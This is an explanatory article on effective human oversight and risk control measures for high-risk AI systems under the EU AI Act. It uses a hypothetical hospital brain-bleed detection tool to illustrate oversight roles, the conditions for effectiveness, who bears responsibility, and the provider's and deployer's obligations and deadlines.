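# Effective Human Control and Risk Control Measures in AI Governance

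## The basic terms and how the requirements fit together

Human control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is people's ability to set, change or stop what the system does. Laws, technical standards and company policies increasingly require it, usually along with risk control measures and testing. Risk control measures are changes to a system's design, safeguards, instructions or procedures that make harm less likely or less severe. Testing establishes what performance people can expect. The European Union's AI Act requires all three for high-risk systems, which are systems in a listed sensitive use such as hiring, or safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. These duties start to apply in December 2027, according to the dates beside *Article 13* on the AI Act Documents website.

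The main legal form of human control is human oversight, in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and intervene when needed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight must be deliberate, which means someone has to appoint the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. By this definition, a nurse who happens to notice a wrong result is not providing oversight, even though it helps the patient. When oversight counts as effective is disputed.

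### A hospital tool

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI tool to check head scans for bleeding inside the skull. The figures are also invented and stay the same throughout. In a year, the tool reads 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show a bleed. It flags 950 of these and misses 50. It also raises false alarms on 900 scans that show no bleed. It clears the other 8,150 scans, including the 50 with missed bleeds.

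Gaube and colleagues use a tool of this kind as a worked example. Its risks are missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary treatment. In their example, radiologists or emergency doctors review what the tool flags and decide on treatment under time pressure. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. One person can hold more than one role. For example, a radiologist who reads scans with the tool and overrides its mistakes is both a user and an overseer.

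### The vocabulary of risk and testing

The company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the hospital that uses it in its own work is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definitions of both terms. A hospital that builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name for its own use is both provider and deployer.

A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider states for it, including the users and conditions of use. Under the Act, statements in sales material count as well as those in the instructions and technical documents. So if the instructions limit the bleed tool to adults but a brochure recommends it for children, the provider will find it hard to argue that children were never part of the intended purpose.

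The Act uses risk terms that are older than AI law, but it doesn't define all of them. It defines risk but not hazard or harm, although the European Commission's *Article 9*, the article on risk management, requires providers to judge the risk that remains from "each hazard". ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard numbered 14971, defines both missing terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a "clear" result on a scan that shows a bleed. Harm is the injury, in this case the brain damage a patient suffers because treatment started late. Between the two is the hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to the hazard. Here, the patient is waiting in a corridor and the doctor is relying on the result. The distinction is useful because a measure can act on either the hazard or the hazardous situation. Better software produces fewer wrong results, and a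 second reading can catch a wrong result before the patient goes home.

ISO defines harm as injury to health or damage to property or the environment. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so it covers a recruitment tool that screens out women, even though the tool injures nobody's health. Article 9 allows a medical device company to combine its AI Act duties with its existing risk procedures, but the company will need to add kinds of harm to those procedures.

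The Act and the standard define risk in nearly the same words, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The hospital tool raises 900 false alarms and misses 50 bleeds. A false alarm takes up some minutes of a radiologist's time and may worry a patient. A missed bleed can kill, so the missed bleeds may well be the larger risk even though there are fewer of them.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the measures are in place. If the hospital has a radiologist reread every scan the tool cleared, some bleeds will still get past both, and the danger to those patients is the residual risk. Both texts require someone to judge that this risk is acceptable, but neither gives a figure. ISO requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria and lets it choose the acceptable level.

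People often confuse verification with validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need in real use. If the specification requires a flag within a set number of minutes, a timed trial verifies it. But if the flags arrive in a mailbox that nobody opens at night, patients wait just as long as before, so the tool fails validation even though it meets its specification. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, places validation earlier, as a check that the specification itself meets the needs of users, developers or society. It calls such validation "fundamentally challenging", because what a society needs from a system is much harder to write down than a response time.

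In the AI Act, as is usual in machine learning, "validation data" are the data developers use to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings. "Testing data" are the data for an independent evaluation before release. A provider that reports excellent results on validation data has therefore not shown that the tool works on scans that played no part in its tuning, let alone that it works in a hospital.

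### Why no requirement works alone

People can correct only the errors they notice in time. Gaube and colleagues say that detecting errors depends on three conditions: the errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to spot them, and the available interventions must work. The hospital tool's false alarms are more detectable than its missed bleeds, because the tool marks a region and the radiologist looks there and sees no blood. Nothing prompts the radiologist to check a missed bleed, which looks like any other cleared scan on the worklist. A radiologist who finds it in an audit the next week has detected the error, but the patient needed treatment on the day of the scan.

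This is why measures have to reduce how much depends on people, but nobody can choose a safeguard against a risk that nobody has identified. Article 9 therefore starts from known or reasonably foreseeable risks, adds those that emerge from data gathered after release, and requires providers to test systems to find the most appropriate measures. Testing is part of the design work as well as a final examination. Knowing only that the tool missed 50 bleeds, the provider and the hospital would have to guess which measures would help. If tests showed that the missed bleeds were mostly small and close to bone, the provider could retrain the tool on such cases or warn about them, and the hospital could send the scans most likely to contain them to a second reader.

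Tests cannot reveal every risk in advance. *Singapore Consensus 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report: early measures may prove unnecessary or useless, while waiting for clear evidence can mean systematically neglecting a risk. It proposes borrowing structured forecasting techniques, which AI developers do not yet use widely, from fields such as nuclear safety and flight control. Knowing the right methods is also not enough, because the survey judges that established methods would probably have prevented some recent AI incidents if anyone had applied them properly.

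People have to deal with the risks that remain after the measures are in place. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's article on human oversight, directs that oversight in particular at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. The overseers need to know what those risks are, and they depend on testing to find out. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must give the level of accuracy that testing supports and that users can expect, the known circumstances that may affect it, and the oversight measures. The European Commission's *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy. If the instructions said only that the tool finds 950 bleeds in 1,000, the hospital's radiologists would know that it misses some but not where to look for them.

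People and control measures, in turn, change what needs testing. A more sensitive setting might find some of the missed bleeds but raise more false alarms, and tired radiologists might then start dismissing correct alarms. Testing the tool alone would not reveal such effects. ISO has a separate clause on risks that arise from the risk control measures themselves.

Compliance checks do not always follow this logic. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into activities that an assessor can carry out. It divides these into controls, which concern procedures, documents and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour, and it treats the two as complementary. Yet all seven of its activities for human agency and oversight are controls. For example, an assessor confirms that an operator can take over at any time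 and that logs record what the system did. These checks establish that the override exists, but the mapping includes no test of whether a radiologist would use it on the right scan.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person acts on it. The guide to human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of an insulin pump. The system proposes the next dose, and the patient fills the pump only after a doctor has confirmed or adjusted the dose based on the patient's blood values. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, an aircraft's autopilot holds the course without the pilot's approval, while the pilot watches the instruments and can take the controls.

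AESIA uses "human on the loop" in another sense, for a person who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. The difference is easy to miss in a contract or policy, and it can determine whether anyone can prevent harm. A pilot can stop a bad turn as it begins. An official who reviews benefit payments afterwards can correct the amount, but the family may already have gone without, and no reviewer can take back a dose of insulin. AESIA advises against review after the event in high-risk uses because the effects on people's rights may be hard to undo.

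The guide acknowledges that approving every action is often impossible when a system handles many of them, but it usually recommends approval for high-risk uses, even at high volume. This recommendation specifies who must act before an output takes effect, but not how much attention each approval gets.

The bleed tool could be used either way. The radiologist is in the loop if the treating doctor receives no result until a radiologist has signed it. If cleared scans go straight to the doctor while a radiologist watches the list and can call one back, the radiologist is on the loop. The radiologist then has to pick out 50 scans from 8,150 with nothing marking them.

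### What earlier automation taught

Engineers faced this problem in cockpits and power stations long before it arose in AI. They used the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a computer runs the process from moment to moment and a person sets its targets, monitors it and takes over when something goes wrong. In the classic criticism, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may become. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operators, who then have to handle the hardest situations with the least practice.

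Operators' physical skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when taking over, which usually happens when something is already wrong. Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge recorded a worry that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need a current picture of the process. Those who ran plants by hand came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but a person called to a sudden emergency does not have time to do this.

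Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

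*Ironies of Automation* is a short review whose evidence ranges from laboratory studies to a report from a single plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Some of the results it cites favour automation. In one set of studies, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. The half-hour limit does not apply directly to radiologists, who have a new image to read each time. The point about practice is harder to dismiss, because radiologists who came to read only the scans the tool flags would get little practice at finding bleeds without a prompt, the skill they would need to catch the bleeds the tool misses.

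Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time each shift and practice on simulators. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they see so few failures. She also found it ironic that companies taught operators to follow procedures and then relied on them to supply intelligence when the procedures didn't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to the specialists who design such jobs. They tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although few of their own solutions would work without it.

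Some failures happen too fast for an operator to respond. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown where the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. In a pressurised water reactor, a failure can develop within seconds, so the response must be automatic and reliable. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

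## What makes human control effective

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not define "effectively". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) expect the courts to define it. Assessors who must sign off before then need a working test, and researchers have proposed two kinds. One is whether the overseer could have understood what was happening and stepped in. The other is whether fewer people came to harm. The hospital with the bleed tool could pass either kind of test while failing the other.

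### Four conditions for the overseer

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of human oversight to be mainly reducing risk. In their account, overseers can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it (causal power), they know that the harm is coming and which action would help (epistemic access), they are able to carry out the action (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions). An overseer must meet all four conditions to be effective.

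Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives an overseer no causal power, and neither does a procedure in which nobody reads the overseer's objections. How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem.

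Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a response. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant lacked it during the partial meltdown in 1979, which Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They had ample causal power, but they believed that too much water was flowing, so they shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

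Self-control means that overseers can decide on an action and follow it through. Someone who is drunk or badly short of sleep may lack it, and so may a healthy, sober person whose job is badly designed. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Rereading the scans that the bleed tool clears is somewhat similar. A radiologist would read an average of 163 scans for each missed bleed and encounter about one missed bleed a week.

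An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests due weight. Without such intentions, an overseer who has power, knowledge and self-control can still do harm, as when a racist overseeing university admissions overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour. Most failures are less extreme. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs pass, and a hiring manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct unfairness may find that the two duties conflict.

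Motivation can also decline. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. Four small design workshops are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but a hospital worried about errors would be most likely to tell its staff to check everything.

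Sterz and colleagues find that the abilities Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists for overseers reflect the first three conditions but include little about intentions. They also argue that these three conditions make a person morally responsible, so they summarize their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An overseer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control therefore can neither be effective nor fairly take the blame.

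Sterz and colleagues are deliberately vague about amounts. For example, they require the overseer to have "sufficient" knowledge without saying how much that is. An assessor can make the conditions more precise by applying them to one harm at a time. Because the bleed tool's false alarms are easy to spot but its missed bleeds are not, the same overseer may be effective against unnecessary treatment but not against delayed treatment.

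### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, consider everyone who designs, deploys or uses the system, not only its overseer. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but they wanted an account that would also fit self-driving cars and other machines. They based it on philosophical work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold a person responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. If the machine counts as part of that process, meaningful human control has two necessary conditions.

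The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. It also requires that the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A bleed tool could go wrong in the same way if it had learned to recognise the emergency department's scanner, where most bleeds turn up. It would do well in that department but miss a bleed in an outpatient scanned on a different machine. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't reveal this, so an assessor has to see how the tool performs when circumstances change.

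The physician interview study *Many roads lead to Rome* applies the condition to clinical decision support, where it would require software that can adjust to moral or factual input. Changing the environment in which a system operates can also meet the condition. For example, if a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane.

The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who is too impaired to make decisions at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. With machines, people other than the operator can also be responsible. For example, a pilot should check before take-off that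 the cockpit systems will allow the right response in an emergency, but if the designers made that check impossible, responsibility may trace back to them.

The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, but nobody meets both conditions, which creates a "responsibility gap". A hospital has the same gap if the provider's engineers know which bleeds an AI tool tends to miss but leave responsibility for the consequences to the doctors, while the doctors accept that responsibility but trust the tool too much.

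On this account, a person can control a tool without being nearby. A manager who understands the tool and sets the conditions for its use may have more control than someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Control also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty because of that control.

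The word "relevant" is hard to apply in practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the choice of whose reasons a system should track to ethical judgement. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes meaningful human control as still vague and contested in law, and *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) finds that the concept does not yet give enough explicit guidance for safety-critical systems. Research on automated driving has gone further than most, and includes a method that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Tracing is easier to use in an assessment than tracking because the assessor can ask for a name and then interview that person.

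### When people act, and whether the system waits for them

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that regulators use "control" and "oversight" as if they meant the same thing. They define control as operational measures that prevent failures, taken before or while the system runs. Oversight detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones, mostly after the event or at the policy level. Their definition of oversight is narrower than the legal one, since the AI Act lists a stop button under human oversight and they would class it as a means of control.

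Detecting a failure prevents nothing unless somebody also has control. Review after the event works well when errors are easy to reverse, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent transfer. Some systems, such as a car's fuel injection controller, are too fast for anyone to supervise as they run, so engineers have to build in limits beforehand. In other cases, people have time to look but do not understand what they see. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software, where even its developers often cannot predict the effects.

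*Effective Human Control and Risk Control Measures in AI Governance* puts the burden of proof on whoever develops or deploys the system. The organisation has to argue that a particular measure is sufficient for a particular risk, and stating that there is a human in the loop is not enough. The paper's template for this argument records when the measure operates, which risks it addresses, what the person does, what has to be true for it to work, how it can fail, and when someone will review it. The entry on what has to be true may be the most useful. A self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain loses that safeguard when the operator starts using it to transport children. The same happens in a hospital that relies on a radiologist's signature if it extends the tool to night shifts when no radiologist is on duty.

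*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles by whether the output would take effect if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and is a "gate", whose act forms part of the decision. If it would, the person is on the loop and is a "switch", who can correct a process that runs without them. For example, a person is a gate if a computer acts only after they approve, and a switch if it acts unless they veto within ten seconds, even if the two screens look similar.

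A switch can work at different times. The person may watch the system live, review its past behaviour in order to change how it behaves in future, or set limits in advance and revise them in the light of experience. The hospital could use all of these arrangements:

| Arrangement in the hospital | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist signs each result before the treating doctor sees it | Gate | Control during operation |
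| A radiologist watches the cleared scans and can call one back | Switch, live | Active oversight, which needs control to prevent harm |
| A senior radiologist audits last week's results | Switch, after the event | Oversight after the event |
| The hospital sets the software to refuse children's scans | Switch, in advance | Control before operation |

The categories in the table can overlap. Manheim and Homewood admit that a factory line with a quality inspector can count either as a machine under outside oversight or as a single system with a person in control, and that management chooses the description.

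Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for people in the switch role who also have the preparation and the capacity to intervene. Someone who must click "approve" on every output and does so without thinking is a gate but not an overseer. They conclude that a well-prepared watcher may protect people better than a careless approver. The Spanish agency AESIA, however, prefers approval for high-risk uses. Its case is strong where harm follows quickly, because a watcher who looks away for a minute may miss the only chance to act. But approval helps only if the approver exercises judgement. A radiologist who countersigns the tool's answer without reading the scan delays the result without giving the hospital a second reading.

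Often the same person has to approve a system's individual outputs and oversee the system as a whole. For example, the radiologist who signs the reports may also be expected to notice when the tool starts to fail. Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem, since people are poorly placed to criticise a process they are helping to run. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level, or showing the approver where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Long use of a system can also reduce independence in a subtler way. An intensive care clinician who has learned to recognise danger through a warning system's predictions can still override any single alert, but may have picked up the system's blind spots.

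### Measuring effectiveness by harm

Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three forms, each more demanding than the last.

In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. If the bleed tool rejects a blurred scan, a radiologist reads it in the ordinary way. This requires someone who is available and aware of the situation, but that person does not have to spot a mistake by the tool. For error detection, the radiologist has to recognise a wrong output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the radiologist to overrule the tool when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

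An example shows why synergy is much harder. The tool alone misses 50 bleeds a year. Suppose the radiologists find 20 of those but wrongly dismiss 30 of the tool's 950 correct flags. The hospital now misses 60 bleeds, even though the radiologists have shown skill at detecting errors. The hospital may still be better off, because the radiologists will also have dismissed many of the 900 false alarms. Whether fewer false alarms make up for the 10 additional missed bleeds depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary treatment.

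Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects a current patient's report. In the systemic layer, a developer or safety officer looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or how people use it. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by using patient reports to demand that the provider retrain the model. One layer is seldom enough. For example, a single missed bleed is very hard to notice, but a review of a year's worth may reveal a common cause, and the hospital could then stop using the tool on patients to whom that cause applies.

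The layers of oversight work only if information passes between them. If a radiologist corrects a tool's error without reporting it, the patient benefits, but the safety officer's records make the tool look more reliable than it is. Adding overseers can also weaken oversight. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system as an example and found a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave problems for the other to handle.

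### Could someone have stepped in, or did harm fall?

The two approaches are closely related. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both the four conditions and the harm-based definition, and Gaube and colleagues use the conditions to explain what monitoring and intervention require. The approaches differ on which kind of evidence should determine whether oversight is effective.

The case for measuring harm is that a patient gains nothing from a radiologist who could have seen the bleed but missed it. Conditions that use words such as "sufficient" also let a generous assessor approve weak oversight. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites the researcher Ben Green's complaint that oversight policies assume, without examination, that people can do the job. It also cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.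 If that is true of the bleed tool, its overseer's power, knowledge, self-control and good intentions do little to help the patient.

Those who prefer conditions can answer that harm figures arrive late and are hard to interpret. The assessor has to decide before the first patient is scanned, and where harm is rare, a year without an accident proves little. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. If the hospital appoints a reviewer in the same month that the provider releases a better model, missed bleeds may drop even if the reviewer never catches one. By checking the conditions, the assessor can also identify what to repair, rather than only that something needs repair. Those who prefer harm figures can reply that trials with and without the reviewer would separate the causes, although the assessor would still have to decide how much reduction is enough. Baum and Laux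 concede that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough".

An assessor can reject a claim of effective oversight if any one of the four conditions fails, because an overseer without the power or knowledge to act can hardly have reduced harm. Meeting all four makes the claim plausible, but the assessor still needs evidence about harm to confirm it.

Neither kind of evidence is enough to decide what to do when the machine is more accurate. Suppose trials showed that the tool alone missed fewer bleeds than the tool and the radiologists together, with no other drawback. If missed bleeds were the only criterion, the hospital should use the tool alone. Some people would object on principle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the view, held by the Holy See among others, that it is wrong to let a machine, however advanced, control a person's life or death. That view arose in the debate on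 weapons, but Wilson and colleagues see the same worries about dignity and responsibility in healthcare and finance.

The best reply to the principle that a human should decide is that following it can harm people. If a human reading scans misses more bleeds than an AI system would, each additional miss injures a patient, whose dignity also counts. This reply is strongest in diagnosis, where patients mostly want the right answer. It is weaker for asylum or parole, where people may reasonably want a decision-maker who can listen to them and answer for the outcome. Defenders of human judgement can add that the AI Act counts damage to fundamental rights as harm, so a full measure of harm would have to include the wrong of having nobody answerable for the decision.

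Responsibility is easier to preserve than dignity. Under the tracing condition, a clinical director can be responsible without reading any scans, provided they understand the tool's limits, authorise its use and accept the consequences. But if letting a machine make the decision at all violates dignity, it remains wrong even when the director is responsible.

*Don't blame me* (2026) concludes that overseers who are there to prevent ethical wrongs need real understanding and real options, while these may matter less where the aim is only better performance. In its experiment, participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, so it cannot show which arrangement prevents more crashes, but it gives assessors a good reason to ask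 what purpose the oversight serves.

### Who takes the blame

Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system at the operator's expense.

After Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it, and designers had built a control room that hid the water level. Elish makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the person who faced possible criminal charges was the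 safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

Wilson and colleagues describe how an organisation can set this up in advance, intentionally or not. They compare "humanwashing" to greenwashing, because the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. Organisations also have a legal incentive to include a human, because some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Green, whom they quote, argues that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the harm. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also warns of an "illusion of control", but still considers human oversight a necessary safeguard.

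Each side of the dispute about effectiveness can accuse the other of exposing operators to unfair blame. If responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control, then blaming an operator who lacked them is a mistake, and an honest check of those conditions would reveal it. A sceptic will answer that a completed checklist gives a company what it needs to blame the operator, because it shows that the radiologist had the training, the authority and the override button. That is a fair objection to assessing on paper, but it has less force if the assessor watches a shift and asks whether an ordinary person could have stayed alert through it. Measuring harm does not protect the operator at all. A hospital could halve its missed bleeds and still discipline a radiologist for each remaining one, including those nobody could have been expected to find.

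### Questions for an assessor

- Which harm should this person prevent, and is the aim fewer errors, someone to answer for the decision, or both?
- If the person does nothing, does the output take effect?
- Can the person stop or change it before the harm occurs, and has anyone tried this under working conditions?
- What would show the person that this particular output is wrong?
- Could an ordinary employee stay attentive at this workload for a whole shift?
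- What does an override cost the person in time, paperwork or missed targets?
- Who understands the system's limits and also accepts responsibility for its effects? Is that one person, and what is their name?
- How much harm would there be without the overseer, and what is the evidence?
- After an accident, would the blame fall on someone who could have prevented it?

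## Which rules apply and whom they bind

The rules that cover a civilian AI system usually depend on where people use it, what they use it for, whether an organisation built it or only uses it, and when it first went on sale. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which also bind companies outside the EU that sell their systems there. In other countries, the requirements are spread across data protection law, instructions to government agencies and voluntary guidance. Some laws require a human reviewer, and having one can exempt a system from other laws.

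### What makes a system high-risk in the EU

An AI system can qualify as high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, deciding on public benefits and policing.

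The hospital's bleed tool qualifies as high-risk by the product route. EU law treats software that informs a diagnosis as a medical device, and an outside assessor has to certify this tool because a wrong result can kill. The tool may also qualify by the other route, since Annex III includes systems for the triage of emergency patients. It looks much like a triage system because it moves suspected bleeds to the top of the emergency department's worklist.

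Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. Software that sorts job applications by date of arrival would probably qualify. The exception never covers software that profiles the applicants. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before release and register the system, and authorities can ask to see that documentation.

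In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the product route by amending the Act. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that assigns lift cars to floors to shorten waiting times would normally fall outside the definition, while software that stops the lift doors from closing on a passenger falls within it. The change does not help the bleed tool's provider, because the tool is a whole product, not a component.

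The main regime no longer covers factory machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an AI-controlled press should therefore find its duties in that law.

### What the provider owes and what the deployer owes

Most of the duties fall on the provider. It must manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9), design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14), and achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15). Before selling the system, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements.

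Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and, if the tool appears to present a serious risk, stop using it and tell the provider.

The provider can build an oversight measure into the system or leave it for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer remains free to organise its own staff. Each could therefore rely on the other to make oversight work. If the provider of the bleed tool instructs hospitals to have a radiologist review the scans that the tool clears, it has identified a measure, but the hospital decides how many radiologists will share the 8,150 extra readings a year. The Act specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification,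 such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

A deployer can also become a provider without intending to. If a hospital starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency patients, it turns the chatbot into a high-risk system, and Article 25 makes the hospital responsible for the provider's duties. Since the European Union's amendment, the chatbot's maker must give the hospital documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But the maker doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A hospital that ignores such a term would have to prove that the system is safe, possibly without ever seeing its documentation.

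The amendment softened the general duty on staff knowledge. Providers and deployers of any AI system must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Under Article 26, a hospital must still choose competent overseers.

The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the high-risk duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The amendment extends this lower limit to slightly larger companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes as those with fewer than 750 employees.

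### From when

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The text in the Official Journal now requires systems for uses listed in Annex III to comply from 2 December 2027, and regulated products from 2 August 2028. A bleed tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device has until August 2028.

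If the tool also counts as emergency triage, both dates seem to apply. The amended Act requires the provider of such a system to follow the assessment procedure in product law, but it does not expressly specify which date applies. A cautious provider would plan for December 2027.

If a provider sells a system before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The test is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a provider that sold one copy of the bleed tool in July 2028 could keep selling identical copies for years without meeting those rules. Medical device law would still apply to every copy. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including hospitals that count as public authorities, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

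This exemption gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Retraining the bleed tool on the kinds of bleed it misses could save lives, but if the result counts as a significant design change, the provider takes on the full set of duties. The provider may prefer to add a warning to the instructions instead.

A further decision by the Commission could change what the provider of a medical device has to do. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it may then limit the overlapping requirements. It can limit the articles on risk management, oversight and accuracy, among others, but not Article 26, so the hospital will still have to appoint competent overseers.

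Anyone checking these points needs a current text of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks additions to the original Act in green and deletions in red. Summaries can be less reliable. For example, Orrick's gives the Commission's deadline for limiting overlapping requirements as August 2028, a year later than the date in the Official Journal.

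### The unfinished standards

The Act's requirements are broad, and the EU relies on harmonised standards to fill in the detail. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

The risk management standard is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, went to national members for comment in May 2026. The comment period for the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran until 11 November. According to DIN's description, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, which is also how the older medical device standard works. Two providers of bleed-detection tools could therefore both follow the draft and accept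 different numbers of missed bleeds.

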